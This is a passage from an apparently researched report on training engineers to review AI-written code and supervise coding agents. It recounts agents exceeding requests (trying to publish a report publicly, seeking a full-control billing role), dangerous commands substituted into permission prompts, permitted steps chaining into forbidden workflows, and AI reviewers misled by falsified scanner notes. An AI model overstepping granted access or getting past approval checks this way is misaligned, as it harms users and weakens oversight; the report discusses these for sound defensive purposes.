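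Other experiments have had mixed results on whether AI harms learning. According to the same review, Contractor and Reyes found that access to an assistant raised scores on a later test taken without AI, and most of the gain remained a week later. The people who gained most had used the assistant to explain concepts. In a set of trials with 1,222 people, help from AI improved immediate performance but lowered performance afterwards, mainly among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints. People in these studies also chose how to use the AI, but the results are consistent with Shen and Tamkin's six patterns.

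These results don't show that engineers are losing the ability to review code. Shen and Tamkin measured how well people learned something new in about half an hour, whereas deskilling means losing something they already knew. The quiz also didn't cover security. These experiments didn't test whether a developer who has understood access control for ten years would keep that knowledge through years of delegation.

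There is no direct evidence that regular practice without AI preserves the ability to review. Bainbridge's advice on manual practice makes it plausible, as does the finding that Trio learners who worked without AI were better at reading and debugging the code. A team that wants to try it has to choose between writing code by hand and reviewing code unaided. Unaided review resembles the work engineers now do, and Edmundson's experiment gives some support for practising it. Writing by hand may still be necessary for junior engineers, who have to learn how an access check works before they can notice a missing one.

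The file-upload routine already includes some unaided practice, because the engineer judges the code before the assistant explains anything. To find out whether that is enough, a company could randomly assign engineers to do one such review a week, write one small feature a month by hand, or carry on as usual. Testing them on both flawed and sound code after six months would show whether either kind of practice had helped.

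### When the routine becomes a form

The strongest practical objection is that engineers will learn to complete the steps without thinking. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) warns that forcing functions in code review may teach experienced reviewers to type meaningless text to get past the prompt. Bainbridge had the same worry about plant operators' logs. Haindl and colleagues ask whether the comparison of fixes in their own course might become "a formality".

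The experiments offer little reassurance that engineers will still be reviewing carefully by their two-hundredth review of the year. Participants in Ghosh's study examined more assumptions than they had to, so they weren't just clicking through. But their session lasted about an hour, and they knew that good feedback could earn a bonus.

A team can make empty answers easier to spot by asking for details specific to the change under review. An answer like "the browser chooses the file name, so it could overwrite another customer's passport" is specific, whereas "validate all input" could go on any review. If a colleague can't tell which feature a written prediction describes, the engineer probably wasn't thinking about the feature. The team can check for this by comparing recorded verdicts with flaws found later, or with a few planted deliberately, but not by counting completed forms.

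The routine also has to be rare enough that people can take it seriously. Buçinca and colleagues suggest reserving forcing functions for the small fraction of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. For a web team, these might be changes that touch logins, payments, uploaded files or other people's records. An engineer could then spend ten minutes on an upload function and skip the routine when changing a button's colour. This limit makes the routine practical for individual functions, but it doesn't solve the problem of reviewing the much larger changes that coding agents produce.

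Engineers should also be able to shorten the form. If a question has not changed a verdict or exposed a flaw in several months of records, the team can remove it and spend that time reading the code.

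## How organisations teach and require careful use of AI tools

Engineers can follow a review routine on their own, but only their employer can decide which changes need it and give them time for it. Some employers now combine rules about AI tools with training and automatic checks. Researchers have studied these programmes through interviews and surveys, which describe what companies do but don't measure whether it prevents vulnerabilities.

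### How the parts of a programme fit together

Suppose the insurance company whose website accepts claim documents wants to give its 60 engineers a coding assistant. It starts with a policy that sorts work by the harm a mistake could do. Engineers may use the assistant for page layouts and reports, with an ordinary review of the results. Work that involves logins, payments or customers' records also needs written security requirements and a second reviewer. Nobody may paste customer data or passwords into a prompt.

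Engineers then have to recognise which group a change belongs to, which is harder than it looks. The profile endpoint belongs in the strict group because it changes the address to which the site sends password resets, even though it looks like a routine form. The company therefore trains engineers before it gives them access to the assistant. In a short session, they sort real changes from the company's codebase and judge a few pieces of AI-written code, some flawed and some sound.

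Requiring training before access gives people who want the tool a reason to finish the course, which optional training lacks. But a developer who has to wait six weeks for a course can easily open a personal account in the meantime. Help Net Security's *Secure Code Warrior connects developer training to AI usage and code risks* cites Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, in which 45% of employees regularly used AI on company devices, and 67% of those users accessed AI services through non-company accounts. Source code was the type of data that employees most often submitted to unauthorised AI models, though these figures aren't specific to developers.

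Once engineers have access, the company gives them a standing instruction file for the assistant and a short list of review questions. It also appoints a security champion in each team. This is a developer who spends part of the week on security and is the first person colleagues ask about it. When a reviewer finds that the assistant has saved a claim document in a public folder, the champion adds a requirement to the instruction file and writes a test that tries to open a document without logging in. The engineer who accepted the code gets a five-minute lesson on the flaw, and the example goes into the session for new users.

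Finally, the company holds whoever commits code (records it in the project's shared history) responsible for it, regardless of who or what wrote it. Otherwise the author can assume that the reviewer checked the access rule, while the reviewer assumes that the assistant got it right. But this policy depends on the rest of the programme, because engineers can't reasonably answer for flaws they were never taught to recognise or had no time to look for.

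### What professionals said in 2023 and 2024

Few companies had anything this complete when Klemmer, Horstmann and colleagues interviewed 27 software professionals between July 2023 and March 2024 for *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024). The interviewees averaged 14.6 years in the industry and included engineers, team leads and eight security experts. Seventeen did at least some freelance work, so some of the evidence comes from people with no employer to write a policy. Most used ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot, and coding agents were not yet common.

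About half of respondents said their company had no policy on AI assistants. Some thought common sense was enough, and one wanted "no policy interference". A few said their company had banned the tools, mainly to keep code and customer data private. One company had built its own assistant, which checked each request against company policy before passing it to an outside model. Another allowed AI only when the client had agreed to share its data. These rules protect confidential information but don't help users judge the code an assistant generates.

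Privacy rules that restrict sharing code with an AI assistant may make the resulting code less secure. Many participants took code from the assistant but never showed it their own. Without code showing how the company's other endpoints identify the user, an assistant may generate a method that is wrong for that company, and the developer has to notice the mistake. A company could avoid some of these mistakes by approving a tool with adequate privacy guarantees, so that engineers can give it the surrounding code.

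Almost all participants said they read AI code first, many then ran it and fixed what didn't work, and about half mentioned that a colleague reviewed it before it went into the product. Klemmer and colleagues suspect that more had peer review but didn't think to mention it. Most of those who read the code were looking for functional mistakes, and one said he didn't check security at all. Some companies applied the same review to human and AI-written code, which is reassuring only if that review was good at finding security flaws.

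Klemmer and colleagues acknowledge that these accounts may be too flattering, because people tend to overstate how carefully they check and may not admit to using a forbidden tool. The engineers in Bappy's study also counted on review to catch flaws, but someone who observed them working found that it rarely did.

*Insecure by design?*, a 2026 briefing paper by Glas, Nirschl and colleagues, reports that many organisations still lack clear policies and haven't settled who should review AI code. That may well be true, but the paper's source for the unclear responsibilities is the study by Klemmer and colleagues, so it isn't new evidence about 2026. The paper also cites that study for the claim that developers were overconfident in their ability to find flaws. Klemmer's team interviewed developers but didn't test them, so that claim needs support from the experiments.

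### What newer surveys add

*My Code Is Less Secure with Gen AI* (Kudriavtseva, Hotak and Gadyatskaya, 2025) reports a survey of 105 people who write software, conducted between May and July 2024. About half were students, hobbyists or others who didn't call themselves professional developers. Sixty-one per cent said they were more cautious about releasing AI-written code than code written without AI. Forty-four per cent said they spent more time reviewing the security of AI-written code, while 20% disagreed. When asked about risks, 65% chose relying too much on AI without human oversight.

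The survey also asked people to rate how well they wrote secure code with and without AI. About a fifth thought they did better with AI, and about a quarter thought they did worse. Those who thought they did worse tended to be experienced. Among people with more than ten years' experience, 70% rated themselves advanced without AI, but only 10% did with AI. That group was apparently small, and nobody examined their code. Kudriavtseva and colleagues suggest that juniors overestimate themselves because they know less about the risks. Their ratings might also be accurate, since an assistant that hashes passwords properly improves the work of someone who wouldn't have done so.

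If the experienced engineers' doubts are justified, a company shouldn't assume that its senior staff need no training. Their skill at writing secure code may not carry over to reviewing someone else's, which the policy now requires them to do.

The most useful recent source on company practice is BSIMM16, an edition of a long-running study of corporate software-security programmes by Black Duck, which sells security-testing tools. ITPro's *AI-generated code is fast becoming the biggest enterprise security risk* reports that companies are replacing multi-day courses with short, on-demand lessons inside the tools developers already use. The use of open chat channels where teams can get security advice rose 29% in a year. The number of teams that use risk rankings to decide where AI-written code may go rose 12%, and the use of custom rules to catch flaws introduced by AI rose 10%.

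These figures show the direction of change but not how common the practices are. A 12% rise could take a practice from 50 companies to 56 or from 25 to 28, and the article doesn't give the starting numbers. BSIMM16 records what companies do, so it can't show that a short lesson works better than the course it replaced. Companies may prefer short lessons simply because they take engineers away from their work for less time.

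Short lessons will probably help. A lesson about a flaw in yesterday's code is clearly relevant, and the developers in Ryan's survey spoke more highly of relevant training. Repeating lessons through the year might also slow the forgetting that follows a single course. But some skills need longer practice. In the Toronto experiment on prompts, the longest lesson had the most lasting effect. If a company replaces every long exercise with tips, its developers could miss the practice at stating requirements that they need for AI-assisted work.

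### Lessons triggered by a developer's own code

Secure Code Warrior sells a product of this kind called Adaptive Learning. According to Help Net Security, it detects which AI tools a developer uses, down to the lines of code they commit, and assigns lessons to match. It also imports vulnerabilities from a company's existing scanners and assigns lessons on them to the people who work on the affected code. Managers can see which lessons each developer has completed and how they performed.

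SecureFlag, another vendor, sells practical labs in which developers find and repair vulnerabilities in a working application. These labs are longer and closer to real work than a short lesson, and a company could use both. Neither description is evidence that developers later accept fewer flaws. The article on Adaptive Learning promises "measurable proof at the commit level" but gives no measurements. Secure Code Warrior's published figures for its training have the weaknesses described earlier.

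The second trigger also misses some flaws, because it assigns a lesson only when a scanner finds a vulnerability, and scanners seldom detect broken access rules. An engineer could approve the flawed profile endpoint every week without being assigned a lesson on access control, while colleagues receive repeated lessons on flaws that the scanner already catches. A company can correct this by also assigning lessons for flaws that reviewers, customers and outside hackers report.

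Assigning the lesson to the right person is difficult because the developer who last worked on a file may not have introduced the flaw. A lesson on somebody else's mistake feels like an unfair punishment, and tracking every developer's AI use could feel the same way. If managers use the records to judge performance, engineers have a reason to hide their mistakes or use an AI tool that the company can't see.

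A buyer could test such a product by turning on the lessons for a random half of its teams and later comparing how often each half accepted planted flaws. Some of the flaws should be ones the scanner can't find, since the lessons are most useful there.

### Free courses and government advice

The Open Source Security Foundation offers a free online course, *Secure AI/ML-Driven Software Development*, alongside its general course on secure software. It teaches developers about the risks of AI assistants and how to use them more safely, and it complements the foundation's guide to writing instructions for assistants. A company could have all its developers take the course before they get access to AI tools, and add exercises based on its own code.

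In their 2024 joint paper, *AI Coding Assistants*, the French and German cybersecurity agencies, ANSSI and BSI, warn that an assistant is no substitute for an experienced developer and advise companies to analyse the risks before introducing one. They also recommend that developers check generated code and be able to reproduce it. Following this advice literally would remove much of the time saved, but a company could reasonably require it for an access check or a payment function.

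The two public agencies' most practical advice is that if AI makes development teams more productive, companies should enlarge the teams that check quality and security to match. This is the agencies' judgement and not an experimental result, but the arithmetic supports it. If the same number of reviewers must check twice as much code, they have half as much time for each line, and training cannot make up for that indefinitely.

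### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act has a provision on training that applies to most companies whose engineers use a coding assistant. Another provision, which mentions automation bias, generally doesn't apply to them.

Article 4 covers what the Act calls AI literacy, meaning the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to use AI in an informed way and be aware of its risks. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, changed the article in July 2026. The change took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

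The AI Act previously required companies to take measures to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy". According to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy of their staff" and of other people who operate or use AI systems on their behalf. The measures must take account of these people's technical knowledge, experience, education and training, the context in which they will use the AI, and the people they will use it on. Under a new sentence in the Act, companies don't have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

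According to the recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the stricter duty didn't suit every company and burdened smaller ones in particular. Caroli's *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (2026) describes the new duty as closer to an obligation of means than of result, meaning that a company has to make an effort but doesn't break the law merely because an engineer still knows too little.

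The duty applies to "deployers", which the Act defines as people or organisations that use an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional activity. A software company in the EU that gives its engineers an AI assistant fits that definition. So does a company elsewhere if people use the assistant's output in the EU. The Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk or fall under certain other rules. A team that uses only such a tool might therefore fall outside Article 4, though it is less clear whether the exemption covers a commercial assistant that runs on an open model.

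Article 4 of the EU AI Act has applied since February 2025. National authorities received their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), but enforcement can start only where a country has set up its authority.

The article doesn't mention secure coding, and it prescribes no course, test or number of hours. Official guidance from before the amendment gives some idea of what counts. Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025) reports that the European Commission considered that staff who only use generative AI still need training on relevant risks such as hallucination (false output), and that it included contractors. *AI literacy*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says the Act doesn't require a certificate and advises companies to document what they do. Insecure code is plainly a relevant risk for an engineering team, so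 training that ignored it would fit the context poorly. But a company could probably comply with a modest course that has no effect on the code its engineers accept.

Secure Code Warrior advertises that its records of each developer's training support compliance with the Act. These records could be useful documentation, but the Act doesn't require records of that kind, and compliance would not show whether engineers had become better at finding flaws.

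Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). Systems count as high-risk because of their use, for example in decisions about jobs or education, or because they are part of certain regulated products. Providers must also supply these systems in a way that enables overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output" (text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

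An ordinary coding assistant isn't high-risk just because it writes code, so Article 14 doesn't require a company to warn its engineers about automation bias. The article still matters to a team that builds a high-risk product. If engineers use an assistant to write software that ranks job applicants, the article protects the recruiter who will rely on the rankings. It doesn't govern how the engineers review the assistant's code, although other duties for high-risk systems may affect the quality of the software. The Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for most uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

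Even where Article 14 applies, it requires awareness of automation bias, and awareness poorly predicted behaviour in the experiments with programmers. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also point out that the Act divides responsibility for the bias unevenly between companies that provide AI systems and those that use them. The provider must make awareness possible, but it doesn't control the deadlines, staffing and targets that help determine whether people check the system's output.

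### Making engineers answer for AI code

A rule that people are responsible for the code they commit is easy to introduce, and most professionals already accept it. When Klemmer and colleagues described a case in which an attacker exploited AI-written code, almost all the participants held the person who had used the assistant responsible. A few also held the company responsible, and one argued that it should have ensured a review process specifically for AI code.

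Engineers already believe they are responsible, so writing that into a policy may change very little. An experiment suggests that requiring them to justify their performance might work better. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flight task with an imperfect automated aid and told some of them that they would have to justify their performance. Those held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias.

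The result is encouraging because it concerns behaviour, and because accountability reduced both omission and commission errors. Explaining the two errors, as Skitka had done, did not reduce both. But the students expected to explain themselves soon after the task, whereas an engineer may never hear about a flaw, or may hear about it two years later in another job. The students also answered to a researcher who made no other demands on them.

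Professionals may respond differently. In a related experiment with professional pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) found that imposing accountability made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation did check it more and make fewer errors, but this doesn't prove that the feeling caused the checking, because careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. The experiment suggests that an employer can't make people feel responsible just by telling them they are.

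A company could imitate the student experiment more closely with a short, regular conversation. Each week, the security champion would pick a recent change at random and question the engineer who committed it about who may use the feature, what an outsider controls, and how they checked. Because any change might be picked, engineers would have a reason to work out the answers beforehand. The conversation should cover sound code as well as flawed code, so that being picked isn't an accusation and rejecting everything isn't the safest response.

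How carefully engineers use AI tools also depends on what they are held accountable for. If managers praise people for finishing many features and mention security only after a breach, engineers are accountable mainly for speed. One of Bappy's participants described executives who push AI adoption without understanding the vulnerabilities it brings. Klemmer's interviews show why such pressure works. Most participants used AI to save time, some used it to stay competitive, and some worried that it would take over their jobs. One said that a more efficient team needs fewer people to do the same work.

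Some of the time that AI saves on writing code could go to security review. In Kudriavtseva's survey, 61% of respondents spent less time writing code when they used AI, and 44% spent more time reviewing the code's security. In a hypothetical case, a feature that used to take eight hours to write and one to review now takes three to write and two to review, which saves the company four hours. If managers set deadlines as though it saved six, engineers have to cut two hours of work, and review is the easiest to cut because nobody notices at the time.

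Managers can reduce the pressure on engineers by scheduling time for review and letting them delay a release over an unanswered security question without having to prove that the code is dangerous. Without this support, holding engineers accountable mainly determines whom to blame. A target for the share of code that AI writes increases the pressure, because rejecting a bad suggestion then counts against the engineer.

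### Whether to spend on training or automatic checks

A company with a limited budget might reasonably skip most of the training and buy safe defaults and automatic checks instead. These work on every change, even one approved in a hurry on release day, whereas engineers can forget their training within weeks or change jobs. In the Copilot experiment, only three of 44 developers accepted certificates without validating them, because the Java library validates them by default, but none checked the server's name, which the library left to them.

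The measured effects also favour this view. Andročec's paragraph of security requirements cut scanner findings by about a third without any training, while the hospital's phishing training made only a small difference. The sizes of these effects can't be compared directly, and scanner findings aren't proven vulnerabilities. Still, no course on AI-written code has a controlled result as good as Andročec's. On this argument, relying on engineers to notice what a machine could have prevented repeats the mistake Bainbridge described, in which designers automate the work and leave a person to monitor it.

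One reason to train engineers is that defaults and tests can't enforce an access rule until somebody states it. Broken access rules were the largest source of valid reports at the Tallinn company. Glas and colleagues add that conventional scanners may miss known flaws when AI writes them in an unfamiliar form.

Somebody also has to act on the findings, because a scanner that only adds warnings to a long list doesn't protect anyone. According to the Verizon report cited by Help Net Security, organisations fully fixed only 26% of critical vulnerabilities in 2025, and the median repair time was 43 days. A check that blocks the release is stronger, but an engineer who doesn't understand it may bypass it or ask the assistant to remove the warning without fixing the flaw.

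The choice therefore depends on which flaws reach the product. Suppose that AI-written changes at one company contain 100 flaws a year. Sixty are of kinds that defaults and scanners can handle, and 40 break access rules, which set who may do what. Engineers now catch 10% of each kind. Defaults and scanners would stop 80% of the first kind and none of the second. General training would raise the engineers' rate to 30% for both kinds, while the same hours spent only on access rules would raise it to 50% for access flaws and leave it at 10% for the others. These invented figures assume that engineers catch the same proportion of whatever flaws the defaults and scanners miss.

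| Spending | Routine flaws stopped (of 60) | Access-rule flaws stopped (of 40) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| General training | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Checks | 49 | 4 | 53 |
| Checks and general training | 52 | 12 | 64 |
| Checks and training on access rules | 49 | 20 | 69 |

On these assumptions, checks are the better thing to buy first, and they change what the training should cover. Once the checks are in place, general training stops only three more routine flaws, so an hour on password hashing is largely wasted. The answer would be different for a company whose flaws were mostly broken access rules, or one whose engineers routinely ignored the scanner. A company can best tell which case it is in from its record of past flaws.

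The two budgets also overlap. An engineer who has learned to write "only the customer and the staff handling the claim may open this document" can turn that sentence into a test, which protects the document even if people forget the lesson. The company could train a champion in each team to write such tests well, and teach the rest of its 60 engineers to recognise when a feature needs a rule and whom to ask. This would fail if the champions had no time set aside for the work, because requests would wait behind the champions' own feature work and engineers would stop asking.

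## Training engineers to supervise coding agents

A review routine works best when one engineer reviews one piece of code, but a coding agent produces much more. Suppose an engineer at the insurance company asks an agent to let customers share a claim document with a relative. The agent adds a database table, edits 14 files, installs a package for sending invitations and runs the tests. It then submits everything as a pull request, a set of changes that colleagues can review before adding it to the shared code. The engineer has to decide what the agent may do without asking, whether the package is acceptable, which files to read closely, and whether to stop the agent halfway. The most important security decision is whether the relative can still open the document after the customer withdraws the invitation, and that may depend on one line in one file.

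*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* sorts AI coding tools into autonomy levels from 0 to 5, based on what people still approve. At level 3, the agent runs commands and the developer approves the risky ones, so a mistake can damage the developer's machine before anyone reviews the code. At level 4, the developer approves only the finished result. The same product can work at either level, depending on how the developer uses it.

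In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers use agents on their own projects and divided the work into seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching the agent, fixing code by hand, and updating reusable material such as standing instructions. A course that covers only code review would therefore leave out most of what a supervisor does.

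### How often people approve an agent's requests

Many agents ask permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are harmless, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. They also reject 39% of the plans the agent submits, so they do push back when they have something substantial to judge.

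Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous request. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

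Anthropic published these results to promote its classifier, and the article doesn't report how often the classifier blocked safe commands in the test. The testers also worked in an unfamiliar environment with nothing of their own at risk. Developers may be more careful with their own machines, but the real figure could be several times higher than 13.6% and still be poor.

Developers describe their own behavior more favorably. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

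Some approval requests give people little information to judge them by. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and traces 80 partly to automatic approval and 31 partly to uninformative requests. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever that script contains.

Automatic approval isn't always a sign of carelessness. An earlier Anthropic study found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and that experienced users did so more often, according to The Decoder. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They may have stopped checking every step because they had learned which steps mattered.

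In August 2026, Anthropic made the classifier the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans, so many engineers will see far fewer requests. The classifier checks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Adding a flawed profile endpoint to the project is none of these, so the engineer still has to catch the flaw.

### Skills to teach

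No controlled study appears to have tested whether training makes engineers better at supervising coding agents. The exercises suggested here draw on observations of developers and on experiments with simpler tasks, so a company that adopts them should test whether they work.

Setting permissions is the most technical of these skills. An engineer has to predict what a rule will allow, and rules can allow much more than they seem to. According to Anthropic, about half of active command-line users have written a rule that approves some commands in advance, and many of these rules cover any command that starts with `python`. Such a rule approves almost everything, since a Python program can delete files or upload passwords.

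*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientific computing whose agent policy is a good example to study. The agent may edit files in the user's project folders freely but must ask before writing anywhere else in the home folder, because it could give itself more permissions by changing its own settings there. An instructor could give engineers 30 commands from their team's agent logs and have them write rules that allow the safe ones and block the rest. The instructor could then test each set of rules by running the commands in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what an agent can reach, to see which ones get through.

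Written rules don't always improve supervision, however. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent that sometimes exceeded its task. People who wrote their own rules blocked these excesses at a rate 20 percentage points lower than people who approved each action separately. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision, and then usually said yes. Engineers may write better rules, but an exercise should make them choose "allow" or "never" wherever they can. Jarmak recommends widening an agent's authority one type of action at a time, so that an agent with a good record at editing files isn't allowed to change a database on that basis.

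Engineers also need to write security requirements before the agent starts, because it may make dozens of choices before anyone reviews its work. For the sharing feature, they might write that only the customer can share a document and that the relative loses access as soon as the customer withdraws the invitation. To practise, engineers could review an agent's plan that omits one of these rules, then add the rule and a test for it. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that people are already willing to challenge the agent at this stage.

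The test matters because developers rely heavily on test results. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. If the agent also wrote the tests, they may check only its interpretation of the task. If that interpretation left out withdrawn invitations, the tests probably do too.

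When engineers can't read every change, they should choose what to read by risk. Size is a poor guide, since a one-line edit can remove an access check while a 400-line edit rearranges a page. An instructor could give engineers a real pull request with 14 changed files and five minutes to choose the three they would read first, then compare their choices with a security specialist's. The list of packages and any files used to determine who the user is or who owns a record should rank high. For a new package, the engineer should ask whether the feature needs it, who maintains it, and what else it installs.

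Knowing when to stop the agent may be the hardest skill to practise at work, because serious cases are rare. Two incidents inside Anthropic would make good exercises. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. In the other, an engineer asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent tried to use a role with full control of the account. Both times, the agent went beyond the request to finish the task. Engineers could watch recordings of such sessions alongside ordinary ones and press a button when they would intervene. The instructor should count needless stops as well as missed ones.

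Some sequences of actions are dangerous even though each step looks acceptable. An agent might read a file of passwords to find a setting, then send an error report to an outside service. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an approval screen that links each request to the actions that came before it. Engineers without such a screen have to keep track of earlier actions themselves. All engineers should learn to reject an approach as well as a command, since an agent that can't delete a file one way may try another.

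Frequent check-ins would defeat the purpose of using an agent. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users, 11 of whom preferred check-ins at important milestones. For the sharing feature, an engineer could review the agent's plan, the new database table and the finished access rules, and let it work uninterrupted in between.

### Review load at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to code review at a mid-sized software company that paid for unlimited use of AI tools. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a one-year goal of doubling the number of pull requests merged into the shared code per engineer. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

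| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines changed per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. Pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

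By April 2026, the company in He's study labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. It is probably an extreme case, but any company would find it difficult to supervise agents closely at that volume. The experienced developers in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) gave agents only a few tasks at a time and kept complex work for themselves.

Evidence from public projects is mixed. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski et al., 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub received no review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other pull requests, typically by about eight percentage points. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so it may reflect who uses AI most rather than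 how reviewers treat AI code.

### What merge and revert rates show about security

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. They describe the share of pull requests that the company merged as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly. These figures are evidence against a wave of obviously broken code, but they don't show that the code was as secure as before.

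A merge records that a person or an automatic rule accepted the code. Reviewers who don't notice a faulty access rule will merge it as often as a sound one. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) supports this with a study of AI agents' pull requests that drew no discussion. Whether a pull request added or removed vulnerabilities did not affect whether the project accepted it, though few added or removed any.

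A team reverts a change only after somebody notices a problem, and a flaw like the one in the profile endpoint goes unnoticed until an attacker uses it. Even then, the team might fix the line instead of reverting the whole change. If the share of pull requests with a vulnerability stayed the same while the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, the company shipped about three times as many vulnerabilities.

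None of this means that the company's code became less secure. He and his colleagues didn't measure vulnerabilities, and they acknowledge that their measures miss defects and incidents. The company could find out by having security specialists audit random samples of pull requests from before and after the change.

### Rare flaws among many changes

Better tools should make each change safer, but a team can still ship more flaws if it produces many more changes. In a hypothetical example, one team uses an older tool whose changes are flawed 44% of the time, about the failure rate Veracode measured for the average model. Another team uses a better tool whose changes are flawed only 5% of the time, but it has ten times as many changes to review, so it has more flawed changes to catch.

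| | Changes a week | Flawed | Caught | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older tool | 100 | 44 | 22 (50%) | 22 |
| Better tool | 1,000 | 50 | 15 (30%) | 35 |

A change from the better tool is much less likely to bring a flaw into the product (3.5%, against 22%), yet the team using it ships 35 flaws a week, against the other team's 22. Most of the increase comes from weaker detection, because reviewers who still caught half of the flaws would let only 25 through. They would have to catch 56% to match the other team.

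Reviewers could catch a smaller share of flaws because they have less time for each change. With 50 hours a week for review, a team can spend 30 minutes on each of 100 changes but only three minutes on each of 1,000. Flaws may also be harder to catch when they are rare. With the older tool, reviewers find a flaw in about one in five changes, so they expect flaws and get regular practice. With the better tool, they find a flaw in only about one in 67 changes.

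Psychologists have studied this effect in visual search, where people look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues, 2007) found that people missed far more targets when 1% or 2% of images contained one than when half did. They could still distinguish images with a target from those without, but the rarity of targets made them more inclined to answer that nothing was there.

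The effect may be smaller or larger in code review, which is slower than searching an image and depends more on knowledge. Anthropic's testers also caught fewer dangerous commands after many harmless ones, but boredom could explain this even if their expectations hadn't changed.

The visual-search experiments also suggest a form of training. Brief practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep a better threshold for reporting a target when they returned to images with few targets. Nobody seems to have tested this on programmers, but a reviewer could likewise begin the day with five short code examples, two or three of them flawed, and see the answers immediately.

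Sorting changes by risk also makes flaws more common in what people read. Suppose the team with the better tool reads only the 100 riskiest changes, and these contain 40 of the 50 flaws. If reviewers catch half of them, as they might with 30 minutes for each change, 30 flaws get through instead of 35. If the team sorts badly and those 100 changes contain only 20 of the flaws, 40 get through. The team should also read a few low-risk changes at random to find out what its sorting misses.

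### Relying on AI reviewers

Some would conclude that people shouldn't do this work, and that engineers should learn to rely on AI reviewers and scanners instead. Automatic reviewers don't tire, and in Anthropic's experiment the classifier performed equally well however long the session lasted. Testers refused only six dangerous commands that the classifier would have allowed, so adding a human check would have helped very little.

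That is a strong argument for automating the approval of commands. It is a weaker argument for letting AI judge code, because recognising a command that deletes a database differs from noticing that a feature lacks an access rule. AI reviewers can also defer to other tools, much as people do. *Trusting the Tool* tested this with 916 vulnerable C and C++ functions and the repaired version of each. Language models audited the functions with notes from a static-analysis tool, after the researchers had falsified some of the notes.

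When models were falsely told that a missing safety check was present, their detection rate for real vulnerabilities fell by up to 19 percentage points. False warnings that repaired functions lacked a check did no significant harm, because the models tended to look for the check and find it. An AI reviewer may therefore be least likely to catch a vulnerability when another tool has wrongly declared the code safe, which is when a team most needs a second opinion.

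Suppose a scanner wrongly passes 40 flaws, and an AI reviewer working alone would catch 70% of them, missing 12. If the scanner's assurances lowered the reviewer's detection rate by 19 points, to 51%, the reviewer would miss about 20. An engineer who saw approval from both tools would be wrong to treat them as independent checks. A 19-point drop is close to the worst case in the study, and an explicit false assurance is probably more misleading than a report with no warnings.

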